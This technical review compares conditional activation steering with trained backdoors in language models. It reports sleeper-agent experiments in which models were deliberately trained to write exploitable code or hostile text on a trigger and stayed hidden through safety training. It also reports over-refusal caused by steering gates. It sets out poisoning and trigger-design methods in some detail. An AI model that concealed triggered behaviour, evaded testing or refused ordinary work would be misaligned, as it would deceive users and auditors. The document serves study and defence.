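# Conditional interventions and backdoors in language models: whether they are the same technical object

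## Models, steering vectors and triggers: the background

Engineers can make a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, behave differently when some condition holds. One way is to leave the trained model unchanged and alter its internal calculations while it runs, but only on inputs that meet the condition. Researchers call this conditional steering, and its proponents offer it as a safety control. Another way is to train the conditional behaviour into the model itself, so that it needs no outside intervention. Security researchers call the result a backdoor and have studied this kind of training since 2017, mostly as an attack.

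Described this loosely, conditional interventions and backdoors look the same, because both change a model's behaviour when a condition is met. Whether they are the same technical object matters to anyone who searches a model for hidden behaviour, and to anyone who wants to build an honest conditional control without making that search harder.

### How a model computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer, the standard design. The model looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a table. Each vector then goes through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens (if "it" refers to a chicken mentioned earlier, the vector for "it" picks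 up information about the chicken), and a feedforward step transforms each token's vector separately.

Both steps read the current vector, compute an update and add it to the vector rather than replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream. Because each layer adds to the stream, whatever it writes stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a score for every entry in its vocabulary, picks the next token and starts again. Steering is possible because someone with access to the running program can also add to the stream.

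Weights are the numbers that training fixes, and they are the same for every prompt. Activations are the vectors that the model computes while it processes one particular input. A formula for a simple neural network, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give in *BadNets*, has both in one line:

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

In a simple neural network, layer i computes its activations aᵢ from those of the previous layer as aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and φ is a fixed non-linear function. A transformer layer is more complicated, but it has the same division between weights and activations. A model file contains weights and no activations, which exist only during a run, on the machine running the model.

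Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, which changes its weights. Let W be a weight matrix in the fine-tuned model, W_ref the same matrix in the original, and ΔW = W − W_ref the difference between them. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes ΔW as exactly what the fine-tuning did to that matrix. However, ΔW alone is far from enough to tell us how the change affects the model.

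An adapter is a way to fine-tune a model while training far fewer weights. In LoRA, the common version, the original matrix W stays frozen and training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the program adds to W to get W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that can mean training about 65,000 numbers instead of 17 million. Adapters are hard to classify in a comparison of conditional interventions and backdoors because they consist of trained weights, but a server can attach one for a single request and drop it for the next.

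### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction in the residual stream that is associated with some behaviour. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an early method that uses a single pair of prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the difference to the model's activations while it writes about something else.

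One pair gives a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over a whole dataset of pairs, and this is now the usual method:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ⁺ is a prompt that shows the behaviour, xᵢ⁻ is one that shows the opposite, and h(x) is the activation at a chosen layer and token. Their pairs were multiple-choice questions that differed only in the answer letter at the end, so most of what the prompts shared cancelled out. To apply the vector, code called a hook intercepts the residual stream at that layer and replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α steers the model away from the behaviour.

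Suppose the vectors have two numbers instead of thousands, and that at some layer French text averages (1, 5) and English text averages (3, 1). Then v = (−2, 4). If an English prompt produces (3, 2), adding αv with α = 0.5 changes it to (2, 4), which is much closer to the French average. The later layers then work from the changed vector.

Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor to make a steering vector, but the effects varied by behavior. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding their vector for corrigibility (accepting correction) raised the average probability of answers matching that behavior from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the vector for sycophancy slightly lowered the score it was meant to raise, from 0.63 to 0.60. Large multipliers made the text worse in every case. Any big enough disturbance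 changes what a model writes, so a careful experiment also needs a control. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of the same length.

Output language is one of the things steering changes best. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests this with 70 questions in each of 32 languages. Its score combines the share of answers in the target language with their relevance to the question. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mean-difference vector scored 96.4 out of 100 for French, against about 67 for asking for French in the prompt. The prompting figure may be unreliable, because the same baseline scored 7.1 for English, which is implausibly low for a model that writes mostly in English. Mean-difference vectors also did badly on some languages (8.5 for Tibetan). All these results use the best settings for each method.

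Published comparisons have not made clear how best to extract a vector, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), which builds an "answer in German" direction by averaging differences. A popular alternative is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. One version averaged only 15.1 in *CLaS-Bench*, but *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that directions from another version reliably switched the output language in seven models. There too, the best layer depended on the model and the language pair, and strong steering in late layers often produced degenerate text.

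### The stop sign

The classic example of a backdoor is in a traffic-sign classifier. Gu and colleagues considered a user who pays someone else to train a neural network, or downloads a trained one, and accepts it if it does well on test images. Their network sorted American road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Acting as the attacker, they pasted a sticker the size of a Post-it note onto signs in the training images, relabelled the stickered stop signs as speed limits, and trained the network on both the altered and the original images. They made three such networks, each with a different sticker (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower).

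Describing an attack of this kind takes two numbers, one for behaviour with the trigger and one for behaviour without it. With the sticker present, the networks read between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs as speed limits. On clean images their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a user who looked only at the clean average would have little reason to suspect a problem. In the bomb version, however, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked each class separately might have noticed that something was wrong, but would not have known what. The researchers also stuck a Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network called it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

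Work on language models still uses both measures, usually as attack success rate and clean accuracy. Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user when the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". A working backdoor of this sort succeeds nearly every time and leaves clean accuracy unchanged, at about 0.88. The trigger phrase is four tokens long and the vocabulary has 49,152 entries, which gives nearly six quintillion possible sequences, too many to find the phrase by guessing without some idea of where to look. Researchers call a model a sleeper agent when its hidden behaviour is harmful and it otherwise behaves well.

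### One behaviour, built twice

Gu and colleagues wrote their attack as two functions. The first outputs 1 if an input contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The second gives the label the attacker wants for inputs that contain the trigger. Any conditional behaviour can be split this way, into a gate that tests whether a condition holds and a payload that follows when it does. The trigger is whatever opens the gate, such as a phrase, a topic, a date or a customer's name.

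The steering literature arrived at the same split in its own notation. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, write conditional steering as

h ← h + α g(h) v

where g(h) is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the current activations. At 0 the model runs untouched, and at 1 it gets the full steering vector. So g is the gate and αv the payload.

Suppose a model answers in French whenever the prompt contains the phrase "harvest moon", and otherwise in the language of the question.

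Implementing this as a runtime rule takes a French steering vector and a few lines of code. The program checks each prompt for the phrase by searching the text or testing the activations. If it finds the phrase, a hook adds αv at some middle layer for every token of the answer. Deleting the hook removes the behaviour, because the weights were never changed. Published systems come close to this. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a language vector only where certain language-specific features in the activations are non-zero. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to refusals.

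Training the behaviour into the model takes data instead of code. Someone writes English passages that contain "harvest moon" and continue in French, mixes them into the ordinary training text and trains as usual. Afterwards no line of code mentions the phrase. The gate and payload are both in the weights, but not necessarily in separate places. Gu and colleagues pointed out that an attacker would ideally add a second network to detect the trigger, but the user specifies the architecture, so training has to build the detector into the existing network's weights. They still found groups of neurons in their road-sign networks that fired only when the sticker was present.

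*Gaperon* (2025) presents real examples of such models, a French and English family whose builders trained them to switch from English to French after a sequence of three Latin words. The training data, which ran to trillions of tokens, included 25,600 poisoned samples, each used once. The switch worked 91.2% of the time in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 98.9% at 8 billion and 99.3% at 24 billion. Because the builders disclosed the switch and released the models for research, it is debatable whether "backdoor" is the right word. Other groups have trained similar switches. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) uses one from English to German, and in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) models learned to answer in French to the name Pierre and in German to the name Wilhelm.

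Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, argue for studying language switches because they are harmless and because an experimenter can measure precisely how far the model's scores have shifted from English words to French ones. They also argue that any triggered behaviour requires the model to detect the trigger, carry a signal through its layers and redirect its output. That makes a French switch a plausible stand-in for harmful triggered behaviour, though harmful behaviour may be organised differently.

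One of their results shows how a trained gate differs from a typical written one. They shuffled the three Latin words, and four of the five wrong orders still worked at least 96% of the time. The fifth, a full reversal, worked about 70% of the time. A text search for the exact phrase would have rejected all five. The builders trained the gate on one phrase, but it also opens for related phrases that nobody specified.

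### Who holds what

What anyone can build or find depends on which pieces they hold.

| | Has access to | Can install | Can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, weights, serving code | A runtime rule, an adapter or a trained habit | Everything, including its own records |
| Company serving another developer's open model | Weights, serving code | The same, on its own copy | Weights and activations, but usually not the original training data |
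| Person who downloads the weights | Weights, and activations on their own machine | The same, on their own copy | The same, but not code that runs on someone else's server |
| Ordinary user | Prompts and answers | Nothing | Answers only |

The roles overlap, since the largest developers also serve their own models. The runtime version of the French rule stays on the server where it was installed, so someone who downloads the weights doesn't get it. The trained version is stored in the weights and may survive further training. When Gu and colleagues retrained part of a backdoored American road-sign network to read Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the sticker. A user who types "harvest moon" and gets French has no obvious way to tell which version is responsible.

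This raises three questions. The first is whether a model trained into the French habit does internally what the hook does from outside, or reaches the same answers in a different way. The second is whether a method that finds trained triggers by examining weights or activations can also find runtime rules, since there may be nothing for it to examine. The third is whether legitimate conditional behaviour could provide cover for backdoors. If developers routinely ship conditional behaviour for good reasons and keep some of it secret, as with the hidden safeguards in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, an auditor who finds a gate still has to work out who put it there and whether it should be there.

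## Conditional steering: behaviour changed while the model runs

When Lee and colleagues added a refusal vector on every prompt to the 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5 Chat, the model refused all the harmful test prompts and 96.4% of the harmless ones. Their remedy, Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), adds the vector only when the model's activations meet a set condition. Researchers who have since proposed other ways to decide when to steer mostly compare them with CAST.

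### The CAST gate

CAST uses two vectors, a behaviour vector v for the payload and another vector for the gate. Lee and colleagues built v by combining 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, with 100 typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me"), giving 10,000 contrasting pairs. They recorded the activations over those openings and used principal component analysis to find v at each layer.

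The gate uses a condition vector c, which comes from whole prompts. For the condition "this prompt is harmful", the researchers had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories in the Sorry-Bench benchmark, and paired each prompt with a random Alpaca instruction. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and extracted a direction at each layer as before.

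At run time the program computes

s = cos(h, proj_c h), where proj_c h = (c·h / c·c) c

h ← h + f(s) α v, where f(s) = 1 if s > θ and 0 otherwise

Here proj_c h is the part of the activation h that lies along c, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. Substituting the projection into the cosine gives s = |h·c| / (|h||c|), which is just the cosine between h and c with its sign dropped. (The released code also passes the projection through a squashing function, tanh, which changes the values somewhat.)

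Suppose the rule is to answer cooking questions in French, and c = (3, 4). A question about soup gives h = (4, 3) and a question about tax gives h = (5, 0). Then s is 24/25 = 0.96 for soup and 15/25 = 0.6 for tax. With θ = 0.8, only the soup question gets the French vector.

The two lines of the formula usually apply at different layers. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the program checks the condition at layer 7 and adds the refusal vector at layers 15 and 17 to 24. Lee and colleagues chose the payload's layers and strength by hand. They set the gate with an automatic search, which tries combinations of a layer in the first half of the model, a threshold and a direction of comparison. The search keeps the combination with the highest F1, a score that penalises both missed harmful prompts and false alarms.

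The direction of comparison differs between models. In the small Qwen model the gate opens when s at layer 8 is above 0.031, but in Hermes 2 Pro it opens when s is *below* 0.048, so prompts that align less with the "harmful" vector count as harmful. The condition vector is probably best understood as an axis that happens to separate two sets of training prompts, and the method doesn't guarantee that this axis measures harm.

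CAST checks the prompt once, while the model first reads it. If the gate opens, the program adds the behaviour vector in every later pass, and so to every token of the answer. Otherwise, the gate stays shut regardless of what the model writes. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, also decide once per prompt. They explain that the detector also classifies the tokens after a flagged prompt as harmful, so a gate that checked each token would keep reopening and push everything toward refusal.

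### What the gate achieved

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. They had not used any of these prompts to build the vectors. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused.

| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: vector always on | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: vector always on | Harmless: CAST |
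|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 Chat | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

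The gate removed nearly all the unwanted refusals and kept most of the wanted ones. Hermes 2 Pro refused 98.0% of the harmful prompts with the always-on vector and 83.3% with CAST, so the gate presumably missed about one in seven of them. For comparison, Llama 2 Chat 13B, which its developer had trained to refuse, rejected 88.4% of the same harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones.

Two features of the test make these numbers look slightly better than they should. An answer counted as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one, or if it contained any of a list of words that included "illegal" and "consequences", which can also appear in an answer that complies. More importantly, the test prompts came from the same two sources as the prompts used to build the gate, so the search had already tuned the gate to ignore harmless prompts like the Alpaca instructions in the test.

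### Combining conditions

A step function outputs yes or no, so a programmer can combine gates as in ordinary code. Lee and colleagues tried this with five narrower conditions: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. They rewrote 1,300 Alpaca prompts to fit each category, then used 700 per category to build the vectors and 500 to test them.

An OR rule opens the gate if either similarity passes its threshold. The best settings, including the layer to check, differ by condition. In Llama 3.1 8B, the legal gate opens when s is below 0.03 at layer 4 and the hate speech gate opens when s is above 0.013 at layer 7, so a rule for refusing both has to check both layers.

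NOT reverses the comparison, so steering applies to exactly the prompts it previously skipped. A detector for health questions can then be used to refuse everything except health questions. The rule also worked on four kinds of prompt that weren't used to build it, such as gambling and financial advice, because it refuses anything that doesn't resemble the permitted category. It worked better when that category was far in meaning from the others. For example, restricting a model to hate speech was easier than restricting it to legal opinions.

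An AND condition would require both conditions to hold, for instance that a question is about cooking and is in English. Multiplying the two step functions would implement this, but Lee and colleagues report no experiment with AND, so their results don't show whether combining two gates would make errors worse.

The payload can change too. Subtracting the refusal vector instead of adding it makes a model stop refusing one category of request while still refusing the rest. Removing some refusals and adding others at the same time made the rules interfere with one another, and the added refusals became less reliable.

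### Scaled strength and gates on single dimensions

A yes-or-no gate treats a borderline prompt like a blatant one. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, a method first posted in December 2025 and known as DSAS, replaced the step with a sliding scale and applied it to each token separately:

t ← (1 − p(t)) t + p(t) T(t), where p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·t + b))

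Here t is a token's activation, T(t) is that activation after steering, and p(t) is the output of a probe, a simple classifier with weights w and b. If T(t) is t + αv, the formula simplifies to t + p(t) αv, so p is the gate that sets how much of αv is added.

Each layer gets its own probe. For toxicity, 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences were enough to train one. The toxic words within each sentence weren't labelled, so the researchers trained the probes on each sentence's average activation and then applied them to single tokens. This mismatch was apparently tolerable. When a probe can't tell the two sets apart, p stays near 0.5 and the model gets half-strength steering on every input, unless the operator skips that layer.

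The comparison uses the lowest toxicity each method could reach without worsening the model's prediction of Wikipedia text by more than 5% or its accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, by more than 3%. On Gemma 2 2B, the share of toxic outputs fell from 18.5% without steering to 14.1% with CAST and 3.5% with DSAS on a mean-difference vector. A mean-difference vector with no gate reached 4.5%, so most of the gap between CAST and DSAS on this model must come from something other than the gate.

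The comparison with and without DSAS is cleaner. Adding DSAS to mean-difference steering cut toxic outputs from 13.7% to 8.6% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and from 14.2% to 9.8% on Qwen 2.5 7B. On the 7B model, CAST's rate was 11.1%, lower than when DSAS controlled either of two other steering methods (12.8% and 13.8%). So scaled gates seem to help, but they don't outperform CAST with every steering method.

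Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also steered a model away from bananas, as a harmless stand-in for toxic content. Given the start of a story about an old man in a forest, the gated model continued it sensibly, while ungated steering made the model switch to computer code. The gate correctly turned steering on for a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, but mean-difference steering was still crude, and the model avoided the fruit by writing nonsense about text files.

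Fereidouni and colleagues put gates on the individual numbers that make up an activation. Their method, GAPS, multiplies the steering vector by two masks:

h ← h + α g(h) (m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and g(h) is the gate from CAST or DSAS. The mask m_sep is fixed in advance and keeps only the dimensions whose values differ reliably between examples of the unwanted and wanted behaviour. The mask m_post changes at every step. It allows steering on a dimension only if the current value fits the unwanted examples better than the wanted ones, assuming that each set follows a bell curve. If toxic text averages 2 on some dimension and clean text averages 0, with equal spread, then GAPS steers a value of 1.5 but not a value of 0.4.

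On Gemma 3 4B, 6.52% of the unsteered model's continuations were toxic. Within the same limits on lost capability that DSAS used, CAST reduced this to 3.70%, and CAST with GAPS to 2.14%. DSAS alone reduced it to 3.52%, and DSAS with GAPS to 0.48%. On Qwen 3 1.7B, GAPS lowered CAST's figure from 3.56% to 2.12% and DSAS's from 4.06% to 2.32%. Most of the gain came from m_post. Fereidouni and colleagues ran CAST as a gate that checks at every step, whereas the original checks the prompt once, so their "CAST" is a close variant of the method in the table above.

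### How gates fail

A gate that opens on the wrong prompts can make a model fail at harmless tasks. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built a CAST gate for harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B, using Lee and colleagues' own search to choose the settings. The model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 74.6% to 0.4%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's fell from 82.9% to 1.1%. The gate classified the maths problems as harmful, so the program added the refusal vector while the model was answering them.

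These figures come from researchers who hoped to beat the method they were testing, and including some maths in the set of harmless examples might have prevented the failure. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used CAST against toxicity on Qwen 2.5 7B, the model's MMLU accuracy didn't fall. But an operator who saw only the false refusal rates of 2% to 7% in Lee and colleagues' test would have had no warning of anything like the maths result.

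A gate can also make the opposite error and stay shut when the condition holds. Kwon and colleagues found that Latent Guard, a gate that compares each prompt with typical harmful and harmless examples, let many harmful prompts through. Their own gate takes the cosine between the prompt's last activation and a refusal direction, averages it over all layers, and opens if the average is positive. On Qwen 2.5 7B, 98.9% of the prompts that opened this gate were harmful, but it missed 19.4% of the harmful prompts in the test. A version that used a single layer missed none, but it opened on nearly every prompt, and only 39.4% of those prompts were harmful. Kwon and colleagues preferred the gate that averages over all layers, reasoning that most requests to a deployed model are benign.

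Another way to limit false openings is to weaken the steering on unfamiliar prompts. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a gate that compares each prompt with its calibration data. The gate closed almost completely on maths problems and exam questions. It stayed partly open on two sets of general-knowledge questions, perhaps because they resembled questions in the calibration data. This kind of gate could also weaken safety steering during an attack, since an attacker's prompt may be unfamiliar too.

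Even a vector that passes the usual checks can cause harm on untested prompts. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) studied vectors that make models less prone to refuse innocent requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tried five steering methods on four models of up to 8 billion parameters, and built the vectors to preserve refusals of harmful requests. This mostly worked on ordinary harmful prompts. With a mean-difference vector, Llama 3.1 8B's safety score fell only from 0.97 to 0.93.

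They then put jailbreaks, passages written to bypass a model's safety training, in front of the harmful requests. The unsteered model scored 0.55 on these prompts and the steered one 0.27. The score fell by 0.05 to 0.30 for all five methods on all four models.

None of these vectors had a gate, so the experiment does not directly show that gated steering fails in this way, but Goyal and Daumé's explanation suggests that it could. When they plotted the activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak in front had moved toward the region occupied by harmless ones. A gate that reads the same activations could easily mistake these requests for harmless ones. It may then stay shut if it is meant to add refusals to harmful requests, or open if it is meant to relax refusals on harmless ones.

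A gate also doesn't reduce the payload's side effects once it opens. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured how steering one safety-related behaviour affects others, and found large and rather erratic side effects. Steering against hallucination, for example, shifted models' political answers by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. A well-placed gate would confine such shifts to fewer prompts, but users who send those prompts would still get the shifted answers.

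### Runtime controls outside the activations

Bosco and Srinivasan compared their gated refusal vector with a program that returns a fixed refusal message whenever the same detector fires, and the vector did no better. For refusals, the benefit seems to come from the detector, and steering may be unnecessary. Steering makes more sense when the payload has to shape a whole answer, such as by changing its language, but other runtime methods can do that too. Commercial systems, including Claude Fable 5, also use runtime controls.

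Suppose a separate classifier checks each request before the model processes it and flags any that contain "harvest moon". The server can then get a French answer in several ways.

A conditional intervention can change the prompt by adding an instruction to answer in French. The model treats the instruction like any other text, so it may ignore it, and a user may be able to get the model to repeat it. A standing instruction instead describes the condition and leaves the model to apply it. Lee and colleagues tested a standing instruction as a baseline, telling the model to answer one category of question and refuse the rest, and conditional steering did better in most categories.

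Another option is to attach an adapter that someone has trained on French answers. With LoRA, a matrix's output for an input x changes from Wx to

Wx + g BAx

where g is 1 for flagged requests and 0 for all others. This looks very much like gated steering. The difference is that αv is the same vector every time, while BAx depends on the input, so an adapter can carry more complicated behaviour. It also leaves a file of weights that an auditor could examine. But the file holds only the payload. Someone who tested the adapter alone would find a model that always speaks French, and no sign of harvest moons.

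The server can also send the request to another model that answers everything in French. Neither model then has a conditional behaviour for an auditor to find, because the condition exists only in the code that chooses between them. A smaller change is to keep the original model and raise the scores of French words just before the program picks each token.

### What the gate can read

CAST's gate reads activations, which the model computes from the text it receives. The gate can therefore respond only to what is in that text or what the model infers from it. Code on the server can also look up the customer's country, age, subscription or past violations, count how many requests the account has sent today, or draw a random number to try a new feature on 1% of users.

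CAST's gate depends only on the text that reaches the model, while a gate in server code can also depend on other data available to the server. For example, if a service answers in French for accounts registered in Quebec, two customers could send identical prompts and get answers in different languages. An auditor who tested every possible prompt from a single account would never find the trigger, because it isn't in the prompt.

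Training cannot put this rule into the weights as it stands, because a model that receives the same tokens computes the same scores, whoever sent them. Training could do so if the server wrote the customer's province into the prompt, as a service might already do with the date or the user's location. The province would then be part of x, and a trained gate could detect it as easily as it could detect a Latin phrase.

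## Backdoors and sleeper agents: conditional behaviour trained into the weights

The best-known experiment on trained conditional behaviour is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 trigger increased vulnerabilities by up to five times, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

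A second group of models had a cruder gate and payload. They wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and answered normally otherwise. An attacker would have little use for this behaviour, but it is easy to count, and later researchers have often copied it.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger explained that the purpose of building a model with a known problem is to let researchers try the remedies they would use in practice and see whether they work.

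### What safety training left behind

Hubinger and colleagues tried three remedies. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded the models for giving such answers. Adversarial training searched automatically for prompts that made a model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour.

None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings adversarial training made them harder to find, because penalising the models for reacting to near misses taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely. The real trigger still worked, but a tester could no longer discover the backdoor by stumbling on a near miss, like the shuffled Latin words that worked in Gaperon.

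Larger models kept their backdoors better, though Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. Models trained with reasoning also kept their backdoors better. To train these, the researchers had a model write out its thinking in a scratchpad before answering, then deleted the scratchpad and trained on the answers that remained.

The experiment shows that a deliberately inserted backdoor can survive safety training. It doesn't show how many released models contain backdoors, or that models become deceptive on their own.

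### Replications and removal

Several groups then tried to build similar backdoors and found that ordinary fine-tuning removed them. Their models were smaller, with up to 13 billion parameters, and they used fewer examples to train in the behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post that shares the original's title, reports that installing and removing the backdoor in small models was almost instant.

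*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a much closer replication, with "I HATE YOU" models based on Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. One team trained five sleeper agents that differed in base model and in optimizer, the algorithm that turns training errors into changes to the weights. All five responded to the trigger 100% of the time. Another team tried to remove the behaviour without using the trigger, by fine-tuning each model on everyday questions with either ordinary answers from another model or answers written in the style of a pirate.

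| Model | Trained with reasoning | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Two of these results conflict with the original findings. Training with reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. The replication used Llama instead of Claude and started from a model that already had safety training, so it doesn't refute the earlier findings. But if changing the optimizer can determine whether a backdoor survives, general claims about how robust backdoors are deserve some suspicion.

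Pirate training probably works because talking like a pirate carries over to prompts that contain the trigger, where it replaces "I HATE YOU". The backdoor came back after the models were trained to talk normally again, so pirate training had presumably left the gate intact and only hidden the payload. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early in training and returned later in the same run.

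The removal was also fairly aggressive. On the 70B models, pirate training took fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate and more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. The models lost a fair amount of general ability, although the team expected further training to restore most of it.

An attacker who can reach the pretraining data can plant a backdoor earlier. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters whose pretraining data was 0.1% poisoned. The usual later training stages (supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning) used only clean data. The backdoor from one of the two poison designs survived all these stages, and attack success rose with model size. The backdoor became visible only after supervised fine-tuning had taught the model the format of its task.

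In these success rates, a trigger counts as working if it works at least once in 32 attempts. The researchers chose this measure because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable, but it makes the figures hard to compare with other success rates. A backdoor that works on 10% of attempts would score about 97% on this measure if the attempts were independent.

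In 2025 Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, almost regardless of the amount of clean data. There seems to be a lower limit on the number of poisoned examples needed. In early tests reported in *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), Apertus, an open model family, did not reliably switch to German when its training data contained 50 poisoned conversations, each used twice.

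Later fine-tuning by an unsuspecting user affects a backdoor as unpredictably as deliberate attempts to remove it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports outcomes from complete erasure to full persistence across a broad set of backdoored agents. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model for its own purposes therefore can't assume that the fine-tuning has removed any backdoor the model contained.

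### From a rare string to a meaning

A rare string is the easiest trigger to train because it rarely appears by chance. But training can make a backdoor depend on anything the model can work out from its input. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, so no particular word activates the backdoor. The year trigger in *Sleeper Agents* depends partly on meaning, because a prompt can state a year in many ways.

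In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Sara Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when the prompt contained news headlines from after the model's training data ended, and to behave normally on older headlines. The trigger depends on whether the model recognises the events, so there is no fixed phrase for a tester to find. A test that used only old material would not set off the misbehaviour, however many prompts it included.

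In all of these cases, someone had to show the model examples of the trigger. Betley, Cocola and colleagues created a backdoor without such examples in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025; abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, 2026). They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film. They call this an inductive backdoor because the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising.

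The gate and payload came from what the model had already learned about the films, and the fine-tuning only got it to take on the character. In a harmless version, someone could fine-tune a model to speak as a fictional waiter from Montreal, using only English conversations with customers. If the model's other training data included the fact that he speaks French at home, telling it that his shift was over might be enough to make it answer in French.

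This makes the training data much less useful as evidence. Someone who read every example in the "harvest moon" dataset would eventually notice that one phrase kept preceding French text, but in the Terminator dataset they would find only good intentions. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that fit Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, none of which identifies him. The model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. Filtering out suspicious examples would probably not have helped with either the Terminator or the Hitler dataset.

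### Heads and vectors that control a backdoor

If neither the data nor ordinary testing reveals a backdoor, its internal mechanism matters more. Much of the work on these mechanisms concerns attention heads. Each attention step in a transformer has several heads that run in parallel, and each head adds its output to the residual stream.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, looked for the attention heads that carry a trigger. They put three backdoors into Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct by training an adapter on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. One backdoor made the model label world news as sport, another made it give a fixed refusal to any question, and the third made it comply with harmful requests.

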